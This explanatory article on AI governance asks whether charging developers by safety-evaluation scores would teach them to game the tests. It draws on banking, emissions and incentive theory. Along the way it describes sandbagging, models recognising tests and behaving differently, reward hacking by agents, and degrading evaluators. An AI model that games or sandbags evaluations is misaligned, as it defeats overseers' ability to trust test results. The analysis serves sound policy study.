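# Would tying regulatory costs to safety evaluation scores teach AI developers to optimize for looking safe?

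## What a charge based on safety evaluation scores would be

A score-based charge is a regulatory burden whose size depends on how an AI model scores in a safety evaluation. The burden can be money, time, extra inspection or limits on what the developer may do with the model. The closest precedent is in banking, where a bank with riskier loans must fund more of its lending with its owners' money. The argument for copying the idea is that a developer who faces a larger charge for an unsafe model has a reason to make the model safer. The argument against it is that the developer can also reduce the charge by test-tuning, meaning work that raises a score without a matching gain in what the score should measure.

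### Safety evaluations and capability evaluations

An evaluation gives a model a set of prompts or tasks and grades the results. A safety evaluation tests whether the model behaves safely, or whether its safeguards hold. An evaluator might disguise a request for help with a chemical weapon in five hundred ways and count the refusals, or give the model access to a simulated company's email and watch for deception. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things. The evaluator may switch off the safeguards and measure, for instance, how far the model gets in breaking into a practice network.

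Once regulators attach costs to the results, developers gain from a high safety score, which saves them money, and from a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities, where a high score triggers duties. A developer can inflate a safety score by training the model on the test questions or on very similar ones. Deflating a capability score takes less work, because the developer only has to give the model poor instructions, few tools or too little time, and report the result. The model may also lower its own score. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites evidence that the most advanced models can choose to underperform on evaluations they recognise, which researchers call sandbagging.

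Risk managers already join the two measurements in a single rule. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the policies in which twelve AI companies describe how they handle catastrophic risks. They judged those policies against a scheme with two sorts of indicator. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, and a key control indicator is a measurable stand-in for how well the protections work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one, and if the developer cannot manage that, it should pause. A rule of this kind might read: if the model can walk a novice through making a pathogen, then its safeguards must stop 99% of attempts to get that help. The first half is a capability evaluation and the second a safety evaluation. (The match is not perfect,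 since control indicators also cover things like protection against theft of the model, which no test of the model's behaviour would pick up.)

The pairing matters for a charge because a safety score alone can be ambiguous. A model that gives no useful answer about nerve agents may be refusing, or it may lack the chemistry knowledge to help. Either would earn full marks on a simple refusal test, but only the model that is refusing will become dangerous if somebody finds a way around its refusals.

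A charge also has to be based on a number, and Stelling and colleagues found that developers had committed to few. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. A regulator who wanted to charge by score would have to write most of the measurable standards itself.

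### The forms a charge can take

The most literal copy of the banking rule is a reserve, which is money the developer sets aside in proportion to the risk its scores indicate. The developer still owns the money but can't spend it on chips or salaries, and it is there to pay victims if the model causes harm. A fee is simpler and harsher, because the developer gives up the money permanently. An insurance premium works like a fee, except that an insurer sets the amount. The insurer loses money if it trusts a score that makes the model look safer than it is, so it has its own reason to check.

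Other charges involve no payment to anyone outside the company. Mehta's proposal, which covers models that developers use internally, would require a larger safety budget, more time and more rounds of independent audit for riskier deployments. Those requirements would then become operating limits, such as isolating the model from networks, restricting its tools and capping how fast the developer may roll it out. Delay could easily cost the most. A developer that expects 6 billion dollars a year from a new model gives up about 500 million for every month it waits, and few regulators would dare to set a fee that high.

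Whatever the form, the charge can slide or it can jump. Suppose a safety test runs from 0 to 100 and the highest possible charge is 100 million dollars. Under a sliding charge the developer might pay

charge = 100 million × (1 − score / 100),

so that every extra point saves 1 million dollars, whether the model stands at 40 or at 95. Under a pass-or-fail threshold at 90, the developer pays the full 100 million below the line and nothing above it. Going from 60 to 70 then saves nothing at all, while going from 89 to 90 saves everything.

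A sliding charge gives developers a small reward for any improvement in score, real or apparent. A threshold gives no incentive to developers whose models have no hope of passing, and a very strong one to those whose models fall just short. Those developers can exploit ordinary measurement noise. If a model's true score is 89 and it has a one-in-three chance of reaching the passing score of 90 on any given run, a developer who can run the test three times and submit the best result will pass about 70% of the time without changing the model. Under the sliding charge, submitting the best of three runs would gain a point or two, worth a million or two. Mehta prefers sliding requirements partly because hard triggers invite gaming, but keeps some triggers so that a model that crosses a dangerous-capability line declared in advance would face tighter controls at once. A sliding charge based on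 past averages would respond too slowly for that.

### How banks came to pay by estimated risk

Most of the money a bank lends is borrowed from depositors and others. The rest is capital, which comes from the bank's owners. When borrowers fail to repay, the owners lose their money first, so depositors are safe as long as the capital lasts. Regulators therefore set a capital requirement, the minimum share of a bank's funding that must come from its owners. The Basel Committee, a body of banking supervisors, sets the international standards, and each country's supervisor puts them into effect.

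A flat requirement would treat a loan to a shaky start-up like a loan to a solid utility. So the rules first multiply each loan by a risk weight, a percentage that is higher for riskier loans, and apply the requirement to the result. The sum of all a bank's assets after this step is its risk-weighted assets. For a single loan of 1 million euros and a requirement of 8%:

- at a risk weight of 100%, the bank needs 1,000,000 × 100% × 8% = 80,000 euros of capital;
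- at a risk weight of 50%, it needs 1,000,000 × 50% × 8% = 40,000 euros.

The lower weight saves the bank money because owners expect a better return than depositors do. If owners want 10% a year and depositors accept 3%, then replacing 40,000 euros of capital with deposits saves 2,800 euros a year on this one loan. On a loan book of 100 billion euros, the same change in weight releases 4 billion euros of capital, which the bank can pay out or use to support more lending. The bank gains this from the lower weight whether or not the borrowers have become any safer.

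The capital requirement therefore depends on who sets the risk weight. Under the standardised approach, the regulator sets it from a table that applies to every bank, regardless of the bank's own view of the borrower. Under the internal model approach, the bank supplies its own estimates, chiefly the probability of default, which is the chance that a borrower fails to pay within a year. Once the supervisor has approved the bank's model, a formula in the rules converts the estimates into a risk weight. This approach draws on the bank's knowledge of its borrowers, which is more detailed than any table. But a bank that lowers its estimate from 2% to 1% also lowers its own capital requirement. There is evidence that some banks understated risk, and regulators later set a minimum for the results.

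For AI, the safety score would take the place of the default estimate, and the reserve or fee would take the place of the capital. Mehta makes this comparison explicitly. Loan defaults, however, are common enough to count. If a bank gives ten thousand borrowers a 1% probability of default, about a hundred of them should default in a normal year, and a supervisor who finds three hundred knows that something is wrong. Nobody can check a forecast of AI catastrophe this way, which affects how far the banking record applies to AI.

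### What an evaluation result is worth in law

As of December 2026, neither California nor the European Union scales a developer's costs to an evaluation score. The federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted would not do so either. These measures instead require testing, regulate the testers, or attach a consequence to a very bad finding.

California comes closest to rewarding a good assessment, though it is still not very close. Two bills on the subject became law there on September 9, 2026. The first sets up a class of assessors called independent verification organizations, according to the signed text on GovBuddy, a legislation-tracking service (*SB 813*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for choosing them. An assessor may charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee, but the fee may not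 depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire an assessor, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

The one benefit a developer gets from submitting to an audit is possible help in a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from the AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". On a literal reading, the clause makes the audit itself relevant and does not mention passing it. A court would presumably want to know what the auditors found, in which case a good report would help the developer and a bad one might hurt it. Either way, the benefit is uncertain, it arises only if there is a lawsuit, and no score determines its size.

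The March 2025 version of SB 813 was much stronger. Private organisations would have certified AI models, and a developer whose model was certified at the time of an injury would have had an affirmative defence, a legal argument that defeats a claim even if the injured person proves the facts. The only exception was intentional misconduct. As a charge, this was a pass-or-fail threshold with a very large sum at stake, because a certified developer would avoid damages for injury or lost property. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for lawmakers, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), objected that people who have immunity lose their reason to take care, and that injured people would have to absorb losses they did not cause. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

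The reward shrank as the bill was amended. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a Californian news organisation's record of the bill's versions, shows that a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care replaced the full defence. An injured person could overturn this presumption with evidence. Later amendments removed the presumption too. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* describes a later version that distinguished a minimum compliance standard from an advanced safety standard, with assessors who were to be experts in judging whether a system substantially exceeded the minimum. Two grades are far from a sliding scale. A later legislature could still have attached a discount to them, but the final law does not include them.

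The companion law covers the auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with California's AI rules. Auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous twelve months. Their report must set out the results, suggest remedies for each deficiency where appropriate, and state what the audit did not cover. The report goes to the company that commissioned it, and the law attaches no reward or cost to its findings. A score-based charge would still need rules like these, because it could be no more reliable than the auditor who produces the score.

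California already has one fine that depends on a developer's safety policy. An earlier law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish such a policy, and Stelling and colleagues report that breaking the policy can cost up to 1 million dollars per violation, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fine applies when a developer breaks its own commitments, whatever its model's scores, so if anything it favours companies that commit to little.

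The EU AI Act also uses a threshold, but bases it on training computation rather than a test score. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains, the Act uses a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". Developers of those models must evaluate them, test them against deliberate attack and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets its criteria. The main merit of computation is that it is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger, and the paper argues that regulators should not use it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

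The Act gives no discount for a good safety score. The developer has to run the evaluation and address the risks it finds, and faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for neglecting those duties. The Act does create a small incentive to look less capable. A developer whose model is over the threshold may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and weak results on capability evaluations would be natural evidence for that.

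US federal proposals are still drafts. Anthropic (2026) set out its position in June in its Advanced AI Framework, which would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would have to engage an independent evaluator regularly. Fines for skipping evaluations or failing to report incidents would grow with the company's worldwide revenue and repeated violations, not with its evaluation scores. One of several options for stopping unsafe models would let an agency act when an evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Passing an evaluation would not make a developer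 immune from lawsuits.

Less depends on the evaluator's finding in the bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their evaluators, again only if the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington,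 D.C., to block the model. The judge would not have to defer to the evaluator's opinion, which Hashim (2026) criticizes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

The only benefit a developer gets from a good assessment under this bill is avoiding court. A model that falls just below the danger threshold costs its developer no more than a spotless one. Developers would still have a reason to look for a lenient evaluator, because evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. After the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state laws.

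The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would set standards for evaluators. It grew out of a discussion draft that, according to *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026), combined compulsory third-party audits with possible civil penalties. These penalties, too, were for companies that failed to meet their obligations.

A developer can still lose sales over a worrying assessment. In 2026 the White House, amid concern about the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, used export-control law to order the company to cut off foreign users. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* recounts that Anthropic withdrew the models from everybody to avoid breaking the order. LawAI called the result a de facto licensing regime. Anthropic lost its whole market for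 those models while the order stood, and no statute had specified what score would have kept them on sale.

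## The case that developers would learn to look safe

Nobody has yet tied an AI developer's regulatory costs to its safety evaluation scores, so the case against doing so rests on economic theory and on what happened when governments charged by score in other industries. The case centres on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a long-standing statistical pattern tends to collapse when officials start using it for control.

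A safety score tracks safety as long as developers have little reason to raise it, or as long as the cheapest way to raise it is to make the model safer. Charging developers more for lower scores gives them a reason to raise them, and it is already doubtful that making the model safer is the cheapest way to do so. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), which compared five safety tests for language models, found that the choice of scoring method changed the results more than the choice of prompts did. A developer with any say in the grading can therefore raise its score at almost no cost, without changing the model.

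### What happened when Europe taxed cars by a test

European carmakers have already faced a score-based charge. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each carmaker's new cars, with fines for exceeding it. If the carmakers had changed nothing, they would have owed an average of 1,250 euros per car. Several countries also tied their car taxes to emissions. All these rules relied on the same laboratory test, then about a decade old, in which a driver takes the car through a fixed series of speeds on a sort of treadmill.

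*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compared cars' laboratory fuel ratings with the fuel that more than 250,000 Dutch drivers bought over twelve years. The gap was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007, but it averaged more than 50% for 2014 models. About 65% of the improvement that the test had recorded since the policy began did not occur on the road.

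Much of this was probably legal. The rules did not expressly bar modified cars, so carmakers removed side mirrors, taped over seams and over-inflated the tyres. They also paid the test facilities. Reynaert and Sallee simulated the car market and estimate that such a policy roughly triples what a single firm gains by gaming the test while its rivals stay honest. An honest carmaker would have been competing against firms with much lower costs.

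### A worker with several tasks

Taping a car's seams for a test wastes a little money but doesn't make the car pollute more. A charge based on a test does more damage if it draws people away from useful work that the test doesn't cover. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard account of this problem. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever was on the test.

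In the model, the opponents can be right even when the test is accurate and teachers respond strongly to money. A worker divides limited time among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If the employer pays for the measured tasks, the worker gives up pay by spending time on the others. In the extreme case, the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with a builder who is renovating a house. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure the builder's care, and the job is worthless without care. The builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat fee and divide it as the owner asks, but will spend all of that time on meeting the deadline if there is any bonus for punctuality.

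For an AI developer, the evaluation score corresponds to the deadline. The unmeasured care would include looking for failures that nobody has written a test for, or arguing within the company to delay a release. The flat fee corresponds to a regulatory cost that doesn't depend on the model's score.

### When a charge raises safety and when it lowers it

Suppose a developer can raise its score through real safety work, which adds *a* points to both the score and the model's actual safety, or through test-tuning, which adds *g* points to the score alone. Each point saves 1 million dollars. The work costs 0.25a² and 0.05g² million, so that each further point costs more than the last and tuning is the cheaper of the two. The developer maximises

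a + g − 0.25a² − 0.05g².

The developer keeps raising its score by each method until the next point costs as much as it saves, which is 1 million dollars. The next point of real safety costs 0.5a million dollars, so the developer stops at a = 2. The next point of tuning costs 0.1g million dollars, so it stops at g = 10. The score rises by 12 points and safety by 2, and the developer has spent 5 million dollars on tuning and 1 million on safety. Doubling the charge doubles the gains to 20 points from tuning and 4 from safety, so a higher charge produces more safety, but tuning accounts for the same share of the score increase. The model is still safer than it would have been without the charge, because the developer in this example would then have had no reason to do either kind of work.

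Now suppose that the developer has twelve safety staff and can't hire more. It assigns *u* of them to safety work that no test measures and *g* to work on the score, and maximises

3 ln u + t ln g, with u + g = 12.

The logarithms (ln) mean that each extra person on a task adds less than the one before. The 3 stands for the developer's own reasons to do unmeasured work, such as its reputation, fear of lawsuits or conviction, and *t* is the reward for a better score. The developer does best when 3/u = t/g, which gives u = 36/(3 + t). With a reward of 1, nine people do unmeasured work and three work on the score. If the regulator raises the reward to 6, four do unmeasured work and eight work on the score.

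Whether the model ends up less safe depends on what those eight people achieve. If a person working on the score adds *s* times as much real safety as a person on unmeasured work, total safety goes from 9 + 3*s* to 4 + 8*s*. The charge therefore makes the model less safe if *s* is below 1, meaning that work on the score adds less safety than the work it displaces.

The harm comes from the fixed headcount. Suppose instead that the same developer can hire freely, at a wage that would have led it to choose twelve people when the reward was 1. Raising the reward to 6 then leaves all nine people on unmeasured work, while the score team grows from three to eighteen. A rich AI company can hire, but experienced researchers take time to find, and the attention of the few executives who decide on a release hardly expands. Real developers are probably somewhere between a fixed headcount and free hiring.

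The effect also depends on how much unmeasured work a developer already does. The developer in the first example started from nothing and could only improve, while the second was already doing a lot of good work that nobody paid it for. The same charge could therefore improve the most careless companies and make the most careful ones worse.

Holmstrom and Milgrom have a formula that covers both situations. If the measurement is exact, then

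best reward = B₁ − B₂ × d,

where B₁ is the value of a little more measured effort, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured effort, and d is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort pushes out. If d is zero, the regulator should reward the measured work at its full value. With B₁ = 1, B₂ = 2 and d = 0.6, the answer is −0.2, and it is better to offer no reward at all. The two sorts of work can also help each other, for example if a team builds software to pass the test and then uses it to look for untested failures. In that case d is negative, and the reward should be higher than B₁. Nobody has measured d for an AI developer, and the disagreement over score-based charges is to a large extent a disagreement about its size.

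Developers can respond to a limit on capability, as they can to a charge for poor safety, by working on whatever the measure leaves out. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers pace themselves by limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that the measure is easy to game and would push developers towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that it doesn't capture. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among models with published weights, those with the same perplexity still became more capable about 52% as fast as the leading models of that type. If this holds for the big companies' unpublished models, which Ivanov doubts can be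 assumed, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

### Reward hacking under finite evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the several-tasks model to AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. Reward hacking is what an agent does when it earns high marks by exploiting gaps in its evaluation. Developers usually treat it as a bug and patch each case as it appears. Wang and Huang argue that patching can't finish the job, and they start from five assumptions:

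- the quality of the agent's work has more than one dimension;
- the evaluation captures fewer dimensions than there are;
- the agent responds to the evaluation;
- its resources are finite;
- each pair of tools that work together can add a new dimension of quality.

They prove from the first four assumptions that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into a dimension that the evaluation misses, and normally puts in less. The overall result is always worse than the ideal. The proof depends on the agent giving weight both to what its designer really wants and to the evaluation. An unmeasured dimension gets weight only from the designer's wishes, so the agent shifts effort towards the measured dimensions, which get weight from both.

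The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is. For example, an agent might divide its effort between two equally valuable dimensions, only one of them measured, and give equal weight to the evaluation and to its designer's wishes. If quality on each dimension grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the measured dimension instead of the ideal 50%, but total quality is only about 5% below the ideal. Real agents vary widely in how often they exploit their evaluations. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that tests by the safety company Gray Swan found reward hacking in 0.8% of scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

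The fifth assumption concerns agents with many tools. If every pair of tools matters, ten tools produce 10 + 45 = 55 dimensions of quality and twenty produce 20 + 190 = 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of dimensions evaluated falls towards zero, and a score becomes a poorer summary of an agent's safety. The paper also concludes that gaming must get worse as coverage shrinks, but that doesn't follow from its model. In the model, an agent that nobody evaluates divides its effort perfectly, because only evaluation makes its goals differ from its designer's. With one measured dimension out of 101, and otherwise the same numbers as above, the loss is about half a percent.

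Only some of this applies to companies, which are a different sort of agent. Developers have limited staff, they respond to money, and no safety test covers everything, so the parts of safety that bring no financial reward will tend to get less than their ideal share of effort. Adding more scores would help only up to a point. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes licensing an AI system only if each of five scores clears its own threshold. This would stop a developer from making up for weak shutdown controls with high scores elsewhere, but work that none of the five scores measures would still go unrewarded.

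But the theorem assumes a fixed budget, and a company can increase its safety budget if the charge makes that worthwhile. It also assumes an agent that would do the right thing if left alone, which a company with shareholders and competitors may well not do. Since the theorem compares the outcome with an ideal, it can't show that a charge leaves safety lower than no charge would.

All of that concerns an agent facing a fixed test. Wang and Huang separate this from a case in which the agent degrades the test itself, for instance by producing work so complicated that the evaluator can no longer judge it. They conjecture that agents switch to this once they are capable enough, but say they have only part of a proof. Even so, this second case may well be the more realistic one for companies, because they don't need to become more capable to degrade a test. They can already lobby over what it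 contains, choose among evaluators and limit what evaluators see. European carmakers paid the laboratories that tested their cars, and the AI bill that Anthropic drafted would have let evaluators certify themselves.

### Tuning, recognising tests and cheating

People who say that developers would "game" a charge may mean that developers tune their models to the test, that models learn to recognise tests, or that developers deceive the regulator on purpose. The case against charging by score depends only on the first of these claims.

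Developers can tune for the score without acting in bad faith. A developer might train twenty versions of a model, test them all and release the one with the best safety score, as a responsible company might. If the versions are equally safe and their scores differ only through measurement noise, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the twenty will typically score 3.7 points above the average. At 1 million dollars a point, the developer saves 3.7 million dollars for an improvement that doesn't exist, though everybody involved may sincerely believe in it. Managers are also prone to forget that a measure stands for something else, particularly when their pay depends on the measure.

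*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulated market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. The simulated developers couldn't see how each test weighted different abilities, and they had no option to cheat. They only observed each month which investments raised their scores. Scores still drifted away from what customers experienced when the tests rewarded a different mix of abilities from the one customers needed and investing for the tests raised scores faster. Dave and colleagues built that mismatch into the simulation, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in reality, but it does show that the gap can open without any developer acting dishonestly.

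Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can develop even when scores have no financial consequences. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that it rose in Chinese models from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months. The reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a remark that a test scenario was probably fictional. A charge tied to scores could unintentionally make this worse, because developers would have a reason to keep the highest-scoring version of a model, and that will tend to be one that behaves better when it recognises a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that detected an emissions test and reduced emissions during it, but an AI developer could end up with a model that does something similar without anyone designing it to.

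Deliberate cheating also happens. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) describes a simulation in which certification depends on a company's declaration of where it will use an AI system. With no penalty for a false declaration, honesty was the most profitable choice in only 12 of 500 cases, and about 46% of cases ended with a certificate that the system's real uses didn't support. A large enough penalty reduced that to about 0.2%, the same as if every company had told the truth. Cheating may be the easiest of these problems to deal with, provided the regulator can later find out what was true. Fines for lying wouldn't apply to the developer who released the best of twenty versions, because that developer didn't lie.

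### What the charge might still buy

The best reply is that some real safety is better than none. The developer in the first example produced 2 points of safety that it would not otherwise have produced. If 65% of the gain in European fuel economy was false, about 35% was real, which is a reasonable result for a policy whose test was so poorly protected against gaming. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) similarly finds, in a mathematical model of companies that sell and use AI, that audits and fines increase spending on safety, though they may slow the adoption of AI. The model deals with everyday errors, so it offers limited reassurance about catastrophes.

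Goodhart's law also has exceptions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which optimizing hard for an imperfect measure remains useful, depending on how often extreme values occur. If very large differences in real safety are more common than very large errors in the score, the model with the top score is probably safe. If the large errors are more common, the top model probably ranks first because of an error. But a charge based on scores gives developers a reason to look for large errors, so a test on which those errors were the less common of the two may not stay that way once the charge applies.

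Test-tuning also does harm when people act on the score. Suppose the regulator sees the 12-point rise in the first example and rewards the developer by letting it release the model faster and to more customers. The public is then exposed to the model as much as a 12-point safety gain would have justified, although the model is only 2 points safer. The customers may not object. Reynaert and Sallee calculated that car buyers were better off when carmakers gamed the test, even buyers whom the false ratings had fooled, because gaming was cheaper than complying and carmakers passed on part of the saving through lower prices. Everyone affected by the emissions bore the cost, about 1.2 billion dollars a year across Europe.

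A regulator could discount the scores for tuning only if it knew how much tuning there was. Researchers could work this out for cars from twelve years of fuel purchases, but no such record exists for disasters that AI models have not yet caused.

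## The case for charging by score with safeguards against gaming

People who want to tie regulatory costs to safety scores generally expect developers to game the scores. They think regulators can limit the gaming, and that charging developers nothing extra for unsafe models would be worse.

### Why developers might spend too little on safety

Customers already give developers a reason to prevent some accidents. A chatbot that invents facts loses business, and fixing the problem attracts customers. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this incentive is weaker for rare catastrophes. A developer that makes a catastrophe slightly less likely has little to show its customers, and it may fall behind competitors that spent their money on a stronger model instead.

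As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70% thought safety research should get more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, so Trout infers that developers neglect catastrophic risks the most. That inference is reasonable, but a survey of opinions can't establish how much spending would be enough.

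Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write in *Racing to Safety* that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety. Nobody knows the right ratio, so the figure proves little by itself. Their better argument is that the companies keep the rewards of powerful AI while everybody shares the worst risks.

Competition probably makes this worse. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* looked at the problem in 2023, and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In the model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety, and as more companies join, each puts a larger share into speed. A catastrophe would harm every company no matter which one caused it, so when enough companies compete, they expect to end up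 worse off on average, but they keep racing anyway.

The model doesn't support every kind of charge, however. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that when there are few companies, giving each one more resources can make the race safer, because they can invest in both speed and safety. A fee takes resources away, so in such a market it could make the race less safe, unless companies spent more on safety to avoid it. The most detailed proposal for charging by score avoids this problem by requiring the developer to spend the money on safety.

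### Mehta's three measures

Mehta proposes safety buffers for the models that developers use in their own research and operations. These are often a company's most capable models, but most existing law applies only when the company releases a product. The buffers consist of extra precautions, as a bank's consist of extra capital, and three measures determine how many precautions a developer must take.

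Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = compute × autonomy × reach.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Autonomy runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most independent system in the industry so far, with unrestricted tools, long tasks and wide network access. Reach also runs from 0 to 1, and measures how many users and other systems a model could affect, relative to the most widely used model. Because the formula multiplies the three, a very powerful model in a sealed environment would score close to zero. A company can quickly connect such a model to other systems, so Mehta sets a small minimum for the reach of any highly capable model. Because the autonomy scale is relative, a model's figure would also halve if a competitor built a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, even though the model would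 be no less dangerous.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the time that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. For each group of testers,

counted hours = hours × independence × access,

and CRTH is the total. Independence is at most 1. Access is 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can retrain it, 0.4 for those with generous automated access and 0.2 for those who can only send it prompts like an ordinary customer. Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders. A high total doesn't mean that the model is safe, only that there is less uncertainty about it.

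The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) measures how consistently the model refuses, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is based on a standing set of hostile prompts and long tasks. Of the three measures, only ARS is a safety evaluation score in the usual sense, because ECAR describes exposure and CRTH describes effort.

A model with a high ECAR, a low ARS or too few counted hours faces more audits and tighter limits on its network access, tools and rollout. The requirements are also stricter for the largest companies, and they tighten for everyone when capabilities across the industry rise unusually fast.

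### A worked example

Mehta applies the measures to an imaginary Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside one large company. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. It has many tools and a lasting memory but can't release code on its own, so its autonomy is 0.70. Although only employees use it, it writes to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products, so its reach is 0.15. This gives

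3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25.

The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10^25, so Model X would seem to escape it. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model's tools can do. The regulator therefore works with ranges, 0.55 to 0.85 for autonomy and 0.10 to 0.25 for reach, and uses the upper ends:

3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25.

Model X is now in the strictest tier. The rule is meant to penalize secrecy, and it does, but here full disclosure about the tools might not be enough to move the model to a lower tier. Settling autonomy at 0.70 while reach stays at 0.25 gives 5.25 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold. Settling reach at 0.15 would be enough by itself, because the result would be about 3.8 × 10^25 even with autonomy at 0.85.

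The testing record looks better than it is:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Counted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| A hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 counted hours, so Model X is 412 hours short. Its ARS of 0.62 is also below the minimum of 0.75, because it reliably refuses simple hostile prompts but becomes less consistent in long tasks under unfamiliar conditions. The regulator restricts the model's network access, stops it from writing to the pipeline until an independent audit is complete, and bars the company from adding users or tools. The company must also let independent evaluators test the model before the regulator will reconsider its tier.

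The thresholds are illustrative, but the arithmetic shows where a developer might look for savings. The safety institute could make up the missing 412 hours in 412 hours of work if the company gave it full access. The company's own team would need about 1,370 hours, which ten employees could finish in less than a month. A developer that wanted to look well tested would probably use its own employees. Mehta would discount hours that only repeat earlier tests, and the company in this example needs an independent evaluation anyway. But the formula alone lets a company reach the minimum almost entirely with its own staff.

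### Gaming and the limits of the banking analogy

Mehta considers seven ways the system could fail and calls gaming "the most structurally important failure mode", since developers would have a direct reason to improve the three numbers without reducing the risk. The main remedies come from banking:

- standard tables for autonomy and reach, which any trained evaluator would apply in the same way;
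- publication of both the developer's own ECAR and the standard one, so that outsiders can see the gap;
- a right for outside auditors to check the figures, with penalties for serious misreporting.

The tables work like an output floor, which stops a bank's own risk figure from falling too far below the regulator's. Mehta mistakenly describes the floor as a cap. The system also uses results from a recent period, from weeks to a few quarters, so one good test day helps a developer little. A developer can't avoid a bad result by testing less, because a low CRTH also leads to stricter requirements.

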